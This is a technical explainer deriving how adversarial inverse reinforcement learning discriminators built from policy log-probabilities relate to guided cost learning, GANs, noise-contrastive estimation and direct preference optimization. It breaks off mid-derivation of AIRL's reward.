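# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning discriminators built from policy log-probabilities, and their relation to direct preference optimization

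## Background: rewards, policies, energies and classifiers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that acts well under it. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), an IRL method described in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's actions from those of a learning agent, and recovers the reward from the classifier. Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from a different line of work, the fine-tuning of language models on human judgements. As described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), it trains a language model with a classification loss on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Both classifiers contain the log-probability that a trained agent or model assigns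 to an action or an answer. Explaining why requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and a few facts about probability models.

### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent is in a state $s$ at each step and takes an action $a$. The dynamics $T(s'|s,a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$, and the reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores the step. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Together these make up a Markov decision process, which is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

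A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Running a policy produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, whose probability Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, writes as a product:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

The agent controls only the $\pi$ factors. A walking robot's dynamics are governed by physics and are usually unknown. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The dynamics append that token to the text, so they are deterministic. One can also treat a whole answer as a single action, with the prompt as the state.

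Ordinary RL looks for a policy that maximizes a given reward. IRL instead uses demonstrations, meaning trajectories from an expert, to infer the reward that the expert was maximizing. A policy copied directly from the expert's actions is simpler to obtain, but it is of little use once the environment changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give this as the reason to want the expert's specific reward and not just any reward that fits the demonstrations, because only the specific reward supports predictions about behaviour in a new environment.

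Demonstrations leave the reward badly underdetermined. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls this problem degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of rewards. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) give the worst example, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good. Ruling out that reward doesn't help much, because demonstrations can still show which action is best without showing by how much. Cao and colleagues note that if the expert always takes one particular action in each state, any positive reward for that action and zero for the rest will explain the behaviour.

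### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

An expert who sometimes takes the second-best action is more informative than one who always takes the best, because the frequencies of its choices indicate how much better one action is than another. Maximum-entropy RL models such an expert by adding the policy's entropy to the reward at each step. The entropy, $\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, is largest when the agent chooses all actions equally often. A coefficient called the temperature sets the entropy's weight. Here it is 1, which loses no generality, because dividing all rewards by the temperature has the same effect on the policy as multiplying the entropy by it.

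Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, define the soft Q-value of an action as its immediate reward plus the expected discounted sum of all later rewards and entropies under the optimal policy. (The formula that Fu and colleagues print for the same quantity starts the sum one step too early and, read literally, counts the current reward twice.) With a finite set of actions, the soft Q-value, the soft value of a state and the soft advantage are

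$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^*(s')],$$
$$V^*(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q^*(s,a),$$
$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

The log of a sum of exponentials is a softened maximum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the version with a general temperature, which approaches the ordinary maximum as the temperature falls to zero.

The optimal policy follows from one comparison of distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$ is never negative and is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal. In state $s$ the agent wants the $\pi$ that maximizes expected soft Q-value plus entropy, and

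$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,[Q^*(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)] &= V^*(s) + \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,[A^*(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)]\\
&= V^*(s) - \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\exp A^*(s,a)}\\
&= V^*(s) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\exp A^*(s,\cdot)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The numbers $\exp A^*(s,a)$ sum to 1 over actions by the definition of $V^*$, so they form a probability distribution. The maximum is therefore at $\pi^*(a|s) = \exp A^*(s,a)$, which means that an optimal agent's log-probabilities equal its soft advantages, $\log\pi^*(a|s) = A^*(s,a)$.

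An example from Ziebart and colleagues shows the effect of the softened maximum. Three routes with equal reward lead from A to B. The first junction separates route 3 from a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2. A model that weights each turn by the exponential of its hard-maximum value gives both turns at the first junction equal probability, so route 3 has probability 1/2 and routes 1 and 2 have 1/4 each. The soft value of the forking road is higher by $\log 2$ because it leads to two equally rewarding routes, so an agent using soft values takes that road with probability 2/3, and each route has probability 1/3.

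Now the IRL problem looks different. Substituting the definitions into $\log\pi^* = A^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \log\pi^*(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')],$$

with $v$ in the place of $V^*$. Cao and colleagues prove that $v$ can be any function of the state at all: each choice yields exactly one reward under which $\pi^*$ is optimal and $v$ is the soft value. They also offer a count that makes the result unsurprising. With 16 states and 4 actions, say, a reward consists of 64 numbers. A policy fixes only 48, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, and the missing 16 are the values of $v$. So the softer expert has given away the margins between actions within a state, up to what each action leads to, but nothing about how good the states themselves are. The $v$ terms have the form of reward shaping, a kind of change to a reward that leaves the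 optimal policy alone.

Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives $r = \log\pi^*$, so the expert's own log-probabilities are a valid reward for explaining the expert, though probably not the reward we want to recover. More recent work adds a rule for choosing among the compatible rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a least-squares representative, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the true reward is sparse or has low rank.

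### Energy-based models and the partition function

The optimal policy above is a small instance of an energy-based model. Such a model assigns to every possible object $x$ a number $E(x)$, its energy, and makes low-energy objects probable:

$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \exp(-E(x)).$$

The constant $Z$, called the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to 1. For a policy in a fixed state, the energy is the negative soft Q-value and $\log Z$ is $V^*(s)$.

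Energy-based models are attractive because almost any function can serve as an energy, including a neural network. However, their normalizing constant $Z$ is unknown, which makes training difficult, as Song and Kingma (2021) explain in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*. $Z$ cancels in the ratio of two probabilities under the model, but it remains in the likelihood of the data, since $\log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$. A training procedure that ignored $\log Z$ could lower the energy of everything without limit and learn nothing. The gradient of $\log Z$ is an average over the model's own distribution, so every training step needs fresh samples from the model, which are hard to draw. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one object to a neighbouring one. When the distribution has several separate peaks, this can take arbitrarily long to visit them all, as Finn, Christiano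 and colleagues (2016) warn in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*.

Maximum-entropy IRL faces this difficulty. Ziebart and colleagues define a trajectory's energy as its negative total reward, so that (with deterministic dynamics) $p(\tau) = \exp(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t))/Z$, and then look for the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. $Z$ sums over every trajectory the environment allows, and four actions and a hundred steps already give about $10^{60}$ of them. Ziebart and colleagues avoided the enumeration with a recursion that works backward from the end states, much as one computes soft values. They used it to model the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers on a network of over 300,000 road segments, limiting the candidate routes to reasonably good ones for speed. Finn and colleagues point out that the recursion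 is practical only in small, discrete domains, and impossible where the dynamics are unknown, as they are for most robots.

When the dynamics are random, weighting each trajectory by its probability times its exponentiated reward produces an agent that behaves as though it could control random outcomes. Levine shows that a single very good outcome then dominates the value of an action, however bad the more likely outcomes are. The soft Q-value defined above avoids this problem by averaging over next states. The two formulations agree exactly when the dynamics are deterministic.

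### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce samples without ever computing a partition function. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator $D(x)$ estimates the probability that $x$ came from the data and not from the generator; they compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Write $p$ for the distribution of the data and $q$ for that of the generator. The objective is

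$$\min_q \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1 - D(x))].$$

Hold the generator fixed and ask for the best discriminator. Each $x$ contributes $p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))$, and one can maximize the contributions separately. The derivative is zero where $p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1-D(x))$, which gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

A neural classifier normally outputs a logit, the log-odds $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, and passes it through the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ to get a probability. For the optimal discriminator $1 - D^* = q/(p+q)$, the denominators cancel, and

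$$\log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \log p(x) - \log q(x).$$

A classifier trained only to distinguish real samples from generated ones learns the logarithm of the ratio of the data density to the generator density. If a sample is three times as likely under the data as under the generator, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.75 and its logit is $\log 3$. When the generator matches the data, the logit is zero everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

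This describes an ideal discriminator with unlimited capacity. In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues alternate between training the two networks, a step or so for each, and hope that the discriminator stays close to its optimum. They also list as a disadvantage that the generator provides samples but no explicit density, so the discriminator has to learn the whole difference $\log p - \log q$ from examples. Anyone who has a policy, however, can usually look up $\log\pi(a|s)$ for any action, so half of the logit doesn't have to be learned.

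### Preferences and the RLHF objective

Language-model training uses a classifier of another kind. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one or to score one on a scale, so developers collect comparisons: for a prompt $x$, a person reads two answers and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model links these choices to a reward $r(x,y)$ by

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \,|\, x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

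where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the first and the second answer to the prompt. An answer whose reward is one unit higher wins about 73% of the time. The logit is the difference of the two rewards, and fitting the reward to the comparisons is binary classification with the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer that the person preferred and $y_l$ the other. Here too the data leave something open. Adding to the reward any quantity that depends on the prompt alone changes no difference, and so no prediction.

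In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, developers first fine-tune a model on good examples, then fit a reward model to comparisons, and finally train the language model $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big].$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen language model, normally the one from the first stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Without that penalty, the model could drift into kinds of text on which nobody checked the reward model, or collapse onto one high-scoring answer per prompt. The objective is close to maximum-entropy RL. When the divergence is written out, the expression inside the expectation becomes $r + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}} - \beta\log\pi$, which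 is an entropy bonus at temperature $\beta$ added to a reward that also favours text that is likely under the reference policy.

AIRL (2017) and DPO (2023) both use a policy's log-probability inside a classifier. In the basic form of AIRL, the classifier's logit is $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)$, where $f$ is a learned function from which the reward comes. In DPO, the logit is the difference in $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ between two answers, with no other learned function. The algebra is similar enough to suggest a common idea, which raises the question of whether the log-probability serves the same purpose in both.

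## A discriminator that is given the generator's density

Maximum-entropy IRL uses the policy's log-probability in estimating the partition function. Finn and colleagues showed that an IRL algorithm that makes this estimate by sampling has the same updates as a GAN whose discriminator is given the generator's density and learns only the remaining terms.

### Guided cost learning

The algorithm is guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, designed for robots with unknown dynamics. A neural network with parameters $\theta$ assigns each trajectory a cost $c_\theta(\tau)$, which is the negative of its total reward. The model of the expert is the one that Ziebart and colleagues used, $p_\theta(\tau) = \exp(-c_\theta(\tau))/Z$. If $p$ is the distribution of the demonstrations, making them as likely as possible means minimizing

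$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cost}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}[c_\theta(\tau)] + \log Z.$$

The hard part is again $\log Z$. To estimate $Z$ without listing every trajectory, the algorithm draws trajectories from a sampler with a known density $q$ and reweights them:

$$Z = \sum_\tau \exp(-c_\theta(\tau)) = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))}{q(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))}{q(\tau)}\right].$$

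This is importance sampling. On average it gives the right answer for any $q$ that covers all the trajectories, but the variance can be enormous. If $q$ is proportional to $\exp(-c_\theta)$, every weight equals $Z$ and a single sample gives the exact answer. If $q$ rarely visits some region of low cost, the estimate is too low most of the time and far too high on the rare visits. So the algorithm also trains the sampler, by minimizing

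$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sampler}}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[c_\theta(\tau)] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(\tau)] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta) - \log Z.$$

The sampler minimizes cost minus entropy, which is the maximum-entropy RL objective with its sign flipped. It is therefore a policy that learns to do the task under the current cost, and the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and improving the cost.

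Training on small batches still broke down often. If no sample resembled a demonstration, the network could keep lowering that demonstration's cost without raising the estimate of $Z$, so the loss had no lower bound. Finn, Levine and Abbeel fixed this by adding the demonstrations to the samples. With equal shares of each, the pool follows the mixture $\mu = \frac12 p + \frac12 q$. The weights then require the density of the demonstrations, which is unknown, so an estimate $\tilde p$ must replace it. The original algorithm used a Gaussian fitted to the demonstrations.

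The experiments tested the method's components on a simulated point mass, with 40 demonstrations from a known distribution. The full method closely matched that distribution's mean and variance. Without importance weights, it found a similar mean but overestimated the variance, and without the entropy term, the variance collapsed to zero. Using a fitted Gaussian increased the divergence from the true distribution only modestly, from about 231 to 273, summed over 100 time steps.

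On a real robot, the method learned to put a plate into a dish rack every time, while an earlier IRL method with a fixed sampler never managed it. With a cost function that the researchers wrote by hand, the robot cracked a plate. On a harder task, pouring almonds from one cup into another, the learned policy got 84.7% of them into the target cup. But when the researchers used the learned cost to train a new policy for new cup positions, the figure was 34%, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a reward that still works when the environment changes. They concluded that on complex tasks the cost explains the demonstrations only locally, and that one can always keep the policy and discard the cost.

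### From importance weights to a classifier

Finn and colleagues start from the optimal discriminator, $D^* = p/(p+q)$. If $q$ is available, only $p$ is missing, and the maximum-entropy model can take its place:

$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\frac1Z\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))}{\frac1Z\exp(-c_\theta(\tau)) + q(\tau)}.$$

The odds $D_\theta/(1-D_\theta)$ are the first term of the denominator divided by the second, so the logit is

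$$\log\frac{D_\theta(\tau)}{1-D_\theta(\tau)} = -c_\theta(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau).$$

The discriminator can be implemented as an ordinary binary classifier with $\log q(\tau)$ subtracted before the sigmoid and $-\log Z$ as a single trainable bias. The transition probabilities are unknown, but they are the same in the expert model and the sampler, so they cancel in the ratio. This reduces $\log q(\tau)$ to the sum of the policy's log-probabilities, $\sum_t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$, which the policy network can compute.

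To see what training this classifier does, write $p_\theta = \exp(-c_\theta)/Z$ and $\tilde\mu = \frac12 p_\theta + \frac12 q$, so that $D_\theta = p_\theta/2\tilde\mu$ and $1-D_\theta = q/2\tilde\mu$. The classification loss becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_D &= \mathbb{E}_p[-\log D_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_q[-\log(1-D_\theta)]\\
&= \mathbb{E}_p[c_\theta] + \log Z - \mathbb{E}_q[\log q] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log\tilde\mu] + 2\log 2.
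\end{aligned}$$

$Z$ appears in the second term and inside $\tilde\mu$. Setting the derivative with respect to $Z$ to zero gives

$$\frac1Z - \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{\exp(-c_\theta)}{Z^2\,\tilde\mu}\right] = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{\exp(-c_\theta)}{\tilde\mu}\right].$$

The best bias is therefore the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function from the pooled samples, using the current model $p_\theta$ as the estimate $\tilde p$ of the demonstrations' density. The equation defines $Z$ only implicitly, since $\tilde\mu$ also depends on $Z$, and in practice it is solved by gradient descent on the bias.

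Next, differentiate with respect to the cost's parameters. The first term contributes $\mathbb{E}_p[\partial_\theta c_\theta]$ and the fourth contributes the rest:

$$\partial_\theta\mathcal{L}_D = \mathbb{E}_p[\partial_\theta c_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{\frac1Z\exp(-c_\theta)\,\partial_\theta c_\theta}{\tilde\mu}\right].$$

The IRL loss with the same samples and weights is $\mathbb{E}_p[c_\theta] + \log\mathbb{E}_\mu[\exp(-c_\theta)/\tilde\mu]$. Its derivative has the same first term, and the second is

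$$-\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{\exp(-c_\theta)\,\partial_\theta c_\theta}{\tilde\mu}\right]\bigg/\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{\exp(-c_\theta)}{\tilde\mu}\right].$$

By the previous result the divisor is $Z$, so the two gradients are equal.

This equality holds only if $Z$ is at its best value for the current cost and the weights $1/\tilde\mu$ are held constant when differentiating the IRL loss, even though $\tilde\mu$ contains $p_\theta$ and so depends on $\theta$. Differentiating through the weights would add $\frac12\mathbb{E}_\mu[(p_\theta/\tilde\mu)^2\,\partial_\theta c_\theta]$, and the gradients would no longer match. Holding them constant is reasonable because the weights are used only to estimate $\sum_\tau\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))$, which doesn't depend on how it is estimated. The equivalence is therefore between the gradients of two different loss functions, and it applies to a version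 of guided cost learning in which $p_\theta$ replaces the fitted Gaussian.

The generator's side is shorter. Goodfellow and colleagues had offered two losses for the generator, $\mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-D)]$ and $\mathbb{E}_q[-\log D]$. Finn and colleagues use their sum, which is the negative of the expected logit:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-D_\theta) - \log D_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_q[c_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log q] + \log Z.$$

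The generator cannot change $\log Z$, a parameter of the discriminator, so it minimizes cost minus entropy, exactly as the sampler in guided cost learning does. With either of the two original losses alone, this would not hold. (Where the paper restates the method for general energy-based models, it prints the energy with the wrong sign in both the discriminator and its loss. For $p_\theta = \exp(-E_\theta)/Z$, the logit is $-E_\theta - \log Z - \log q$ and the likelihood loss is $\mathbb{E}_p[E_\theta] + \log Z$.)

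How close is the discriminator's gradient to that of the exact likelihood? Suppose that the cost can take any value on each trajectory separately. The exact loss then has the derivative $p(\tau) - p_\theta(\tau)$ with respect to $c_\theta(\tau)$, while the discriminator's loss has

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_D}{\partial c_\theta(\tau)} = \big(p(\tau) - p_\theta(\tau)\big)\,\frac{q(\tau)}{p_\theta(\tau)+q(\tau)}.$$

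Both vanish when $p_\theta = p$, regardless of the generator. The extra factor is 1/2 everywhere when the generator's density equals $p_\theta$. *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (2014) derives the same 1/2 for a classifier whose negative examples come from a copy of the current model, and notes that the learning rate can absorb it. But the factor is zero on trajectories that the generator never produces, because the discriminator already classifies them with certainty. It therefore learns nothing about their cost, even if they are common in the demonstrations.

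### A three-outcome example

Suppose there are three trajectories with data probabilities $p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, and the generator's probabilities start at $q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$ and improve until they match $p$. The table shows what an ideal discriminator of each kind has to learn as $q$ changes.

| Generator $q$ | Plain discriminator learns $\log(p/q)$ | Structured discriminator learns $-c-\log Z = \log p$ |
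|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 1.10, 0, −1.61 | −0.51, −1.20, −2.30 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.41, 0, −1.10 | −0.51, −1.20, −2.30 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0, 0, 0 | −0.51, −1.20, −2.30 |

Both discriminators produce the same probabilities at every stage, since the structured one subtracts $\log q$ from its network's output. The structured network's target is fixed, while the plain network's target changes with the generator and ends at zero, where the network no longer encodes that the first outcome is six times as likely as the third. Finn and colleagues suggest that making the target independent of the generator may make training considerably more stable. They also use this independence to explain why generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon's method with a plain discriminator, yields only a policy, because the cost can't be recovered from its discriminator afterwards.

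With a known $q$, one could instead train a plain discriminator and add $\log q$ to its logit afterwards. *Calibrating simplified vine copulas with a noise contrastive estimation approach* (2026) uses this identity to estimate an unknown density, multiplying a known one by the exponential of a classifier's logit. But at the end of GAN training, the logit is flat and the sum is the generator's log-density. In this small example, one could likewise read the structured discriminator's $\log p$ off the perfect generator. So the structured discriminator's energy is most useful when the generator is still imperfect, or when the cost has a restricted form, such as a sum of rewards that depend only on states.

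### Noise-contrastive estimation

*Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) had already used a classifier of this kind. It fits an unnormalized model by logistic regression between the data and artificial noise. The user chooses a noise distribution with a known density $q$, such as a Gaussian, and the logit is the model's log-density minus $\log q$. The normalizing constant is one more parameter to learn. Finn and colleagues' discriminator differs only in the source of the noise, but they do not cite this work.

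Maximum likelihood can't treat the normalizing constant as a free parameter, because raising the scale of the model makes the data look more likely without limit. A classifier can learn the constant because a larger scale also makes the noise look like data, which the loss penalizes. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, prove that with unlimited data and a free choice of function, the only optimum is $\log p$, already normalized, as long as the noise has positive density wherever the data do. If the model has finitely many parameters, the estimate converges to the true density when the model family contains it. In IRL with a neural-network cost, if no setting of the network is exactly right, the factor $q/(p_\theta+q)$ determines which errors count most, so the resulting cost depends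 on the generator.

Bounded weights are another advantage of the classifier. *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012) places noise-contrastive estimation and a form of importance sampling in one family, and compares the factors that multiply each sample in the gradient. In importance sampling the factor is $p_\theta/q$, which is 600 if the model gives an outcome probability 0.6 and the noise gives it 0.001. In noise-contrastive estimation the factor never exceeds 1. In Finn and colleagues' version of guided cost learning, the weight $p_\theta/\tilde\mu$ never exceeds 2, because $\tilde\mu$ contains $\frac12 p_\theta$.

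The choice of noise still affects accuracy. If the noise differs too obviously from the data, the classifier can separate the two without learning much about either. For a normalized model and noise that matches the data exactly, Gutmann and Hyvärinen calculate that the estimate has twice the variance of maximum likelihood with one noise sample per data point, and 1.1 times with ten. They had also proposed fitting a preliminary model to the data and using it as the noise. A GAN in effect does this continually by training its generator. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs describes the methods as strategies for one game: noise-contrastive estimation never updates the generator, maximum likelihood copies the current model into it, and a GAN trains it by gradient descent. *f-GAN* (2016) adds that in noise-contrastive estimation the discriminator, not the generator, ends up modeling the data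 distribution. Finn and colleagues' method combines the discriminator of noise-contrastive estimation with a generator that learns.

*Flow Contrastive Estimation of Energy-Based Models* (2019) later built this hybrid for images, training an energy function against a normalizing flow, a generator made of invertible steps so that its density can be computed. The method worked, but according to *Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models* (2022), the adversarial training still requires careful choices of architecture and settings. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) questions whether the noise should imitate the data. Such noise makes the classifier's task hardest but does not necessarily give the most accurate estimate.

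### Energy-based GANs without a density

Several researchers in 2016 wanted to get an energy function from a GAN whose generator had no computable density. Kim and Bengio (2016), in *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation*, train an energy network and a generator together, and treat the generator's samples as if they came from the energy model, without reweighting them. In the notation above, the derivative for each outcome is then $p - q$ instead of $p - p_\theta$. If the energies are already correct and the generator's distribution is $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$, this derivative is $(0.4, 0, -0.4)$, so training lowers the energy of the first outcome and raises that of the third, even though both were correct. The bias disappears only when the generator samples exactly from the energy model. Their generator also needs an entropy term, which they approximate from the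 scale parameters of its normalization layers because they cannot compute its density.

With pooled samples, the estimate of $Z$ is unbiased only if $\tilde p$ is the true density of the data, so Finn and colleagues' claim that a known generator density removes this bias is too strong as stated. For example, if the cost is zero for all three outcomes, $Z$ is 3, but solving the equation for the discriminator's best $Z$ with the original generator gives about 3.37, however many samples one draws. Their other claim, that the training procedure is consistent even if the generator never matches the data, holds if the cost is flexible enough and the generator covers the data.

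A discriminator described as an energy function can still end up with no information about density. In *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Network* (2016), the discriminator assigns low energy to data and pushes the energy of generated samples up to a margin $m$, while the generator minimizes energy with no entropy term. *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) proves that once this generator matches the data, the energy of each possible sample can be anything between 0 and $m$. If the discriminator still gave some samples lower energy than others, the generator would move towards them and stop matching the data, so the two can reach equilibrium only if the discriminator doesn't push the generator in any direction.

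Their solution is a second push in the opposite direction. They train a cost $c$ and a generator $q$ on

$$\max_c\min_q\;\mathbb{E}_q[c(x)] - \mathbb{E}_p[c(x)] + K(q),$$

where $K$ is a convex function of the generator's distribution. When $K$ is the negative entropy, the optimal cost is $-\log p(x)$ plus a constant wherever the data have positive probability. When $K$ is half the sum of squared probabilities, it is $-p(x)$ plus a constant, and when $K$ is constant the cost is flat on the data. So the learned "energy" owes its logarithm to the entropy term in the generator's loss.

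Dai and colleagues also show that adding $K$ to an ordinary GAN does not make the discriminator recover the energy, because the optimal discriminator depends only on the ratio $p/q$ and is therefore constant when the generator matches the data distribution. Finn and colleagues' method uses the same ordinary classification loss but does recover the energy, because the cost $c$ is only one part of the logit, $-c - \log Z - \log q$. The logit as a whole becomes constant, but $c$ can still vary.

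In Dai and colleagues' experiments on two-dimensional data, all the methods produced good samples, but the ordinary GAN and the version without the entropy term gave flat energies, as the theory predicts. The entropy-regularized versions recovered much of the density. Here too the generator had no computable density, so its entropy had to be approximated, which a policy with an exact $\log\pi(a|s)$ avoids. On a mixture of two Gaussians with weights 0.9 and 0.1, a nearest-neighbour approximation ranked the two peaks correctly, while a variational one wrongly gave the rarer peak the lower energy.

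### Adversarial training when the likelihood is available

If the generator's density can be computed, the generator can also be trained directly by maximum likelihood, without a discriminator. In imitation learning this is behavioural cloning, which fits the policy to the expert's actions. Finn and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the more complicated method, which uses a discriminator.

Adversarial training can work better than maximum likelihood when the generator is too simple for the data. Suppose that a robot's demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and that the policy can represent only a single Gaussian over paths. Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes the policy for giving any demonstration a very low probability, so the result is a broad Gaussian centred on the obstacle. The adversarial generator minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$,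 which penalizes it for producing paths that are improbable under the energy model, so it tends to settle on one side. The behaviour is less varied, but the robot gets past the obstacle. For this to work, the energy function must be flexible enough to represent both routes. Finn and colleagues argue that flexible energy functions are much easier to design than flexible generators that can be sampled from directly.

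Their other reason is that a cloned policy's small errors compound. If it drifts slightly off course, it reaches states that the demonstrations don't cover, makes larger errors there, and drifts further. An adversarially trained policy visits such states during training, and the discriminator penalizes it for doing so.

Both arguments are plausible, but the paper contains no experiment. Its evidence that adversarial training beats maximum likelihood comes from the IRL literature, particularly guided cost learning. The robot experiments in *Guided Cost Learning* support this conclusion only indirectly, because they compared the method with other IRL algorithms and not with behavioural cloning. They also did not test the classifier form, which performed poorly when Fu and colleagues tried it on whole trajectories. The more general idea has lasted better. *Direct Discriminative Optimization*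 (2025) again applies a GAN loss to image models with available likelihoods, in the hope of better samples. It replaces the energy with a second normalized model.

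## AIRL's discriminator: a learned reward against the policy's log-probability

As far as they knew, Fu and colleagues were the first to implement Finn and colleagues' classifier on whole trajectories. They called it GAN-GCL, for generative adversarial network guided cost learning, and it learned poorly. Such a classifier gets one label per trajectory, so 50 demonstrations give it only 50 positive examples. Its logit also contains a sum of log-probabilities over every step, which can vary widely from one trajectory to the next. AIRL therefore classifies single steps. In its basic form, a state-action pair takes the place of the trajectory:

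$$D_\theta = \frac{\exp f_\theta}{\exp f_\theta + \pi}, \qquad\text{where } f_\theta \text{ stands for } f_\theta(s,a) \text{ and } \pi \text{ for } \pi(a|s).$$

The function $f_\theta$ is the only learned part of the discriminator, since the policy network supplies $\pi(a|s)$. There is no separate partition function because $f_\theta$ can absorb any constant, even one that differs by state. Fu and colleagues go on to split $f_\theta$ into a reward and a shaping term, but here it is a single unrestricted function.

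### The training loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Train $f_\theta$ by logistic regression to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's, treating $\log\pi(a|s)$ as a known number.
3. Give each of the policy's steps the reward $\hat r = \log D_\theta - \log(1-D_\theta)$.
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any RL algorithm.

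For the fourth step, Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. They collected 10,000 steps of experience per update on the larger tasks. They also kept samples from the previous 20 iterations as negative examples, because a discriminator trained only on samples from the latest policy can lose what it learned about earlier ones, which makes the final reward hard to optimize from scratch.

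The reward in step 3 is the discriminator's logit, and the denominators cancel:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log\frac{\exp f_\theta}{\exp f_\theta+\pi} - \log\frac{\pi}{\exp f_\theta+\pi} = f_\theta(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s).$$

(The background section of the paper prints the trajectory-level reward with the opposite sign, which would train the policy to look less like the expert. The algorithm and the appendix have the right sign.) The average of $-\log\pi(a|s)$ over the policy's own actions is its entropy, so over an episode the policy maximizes

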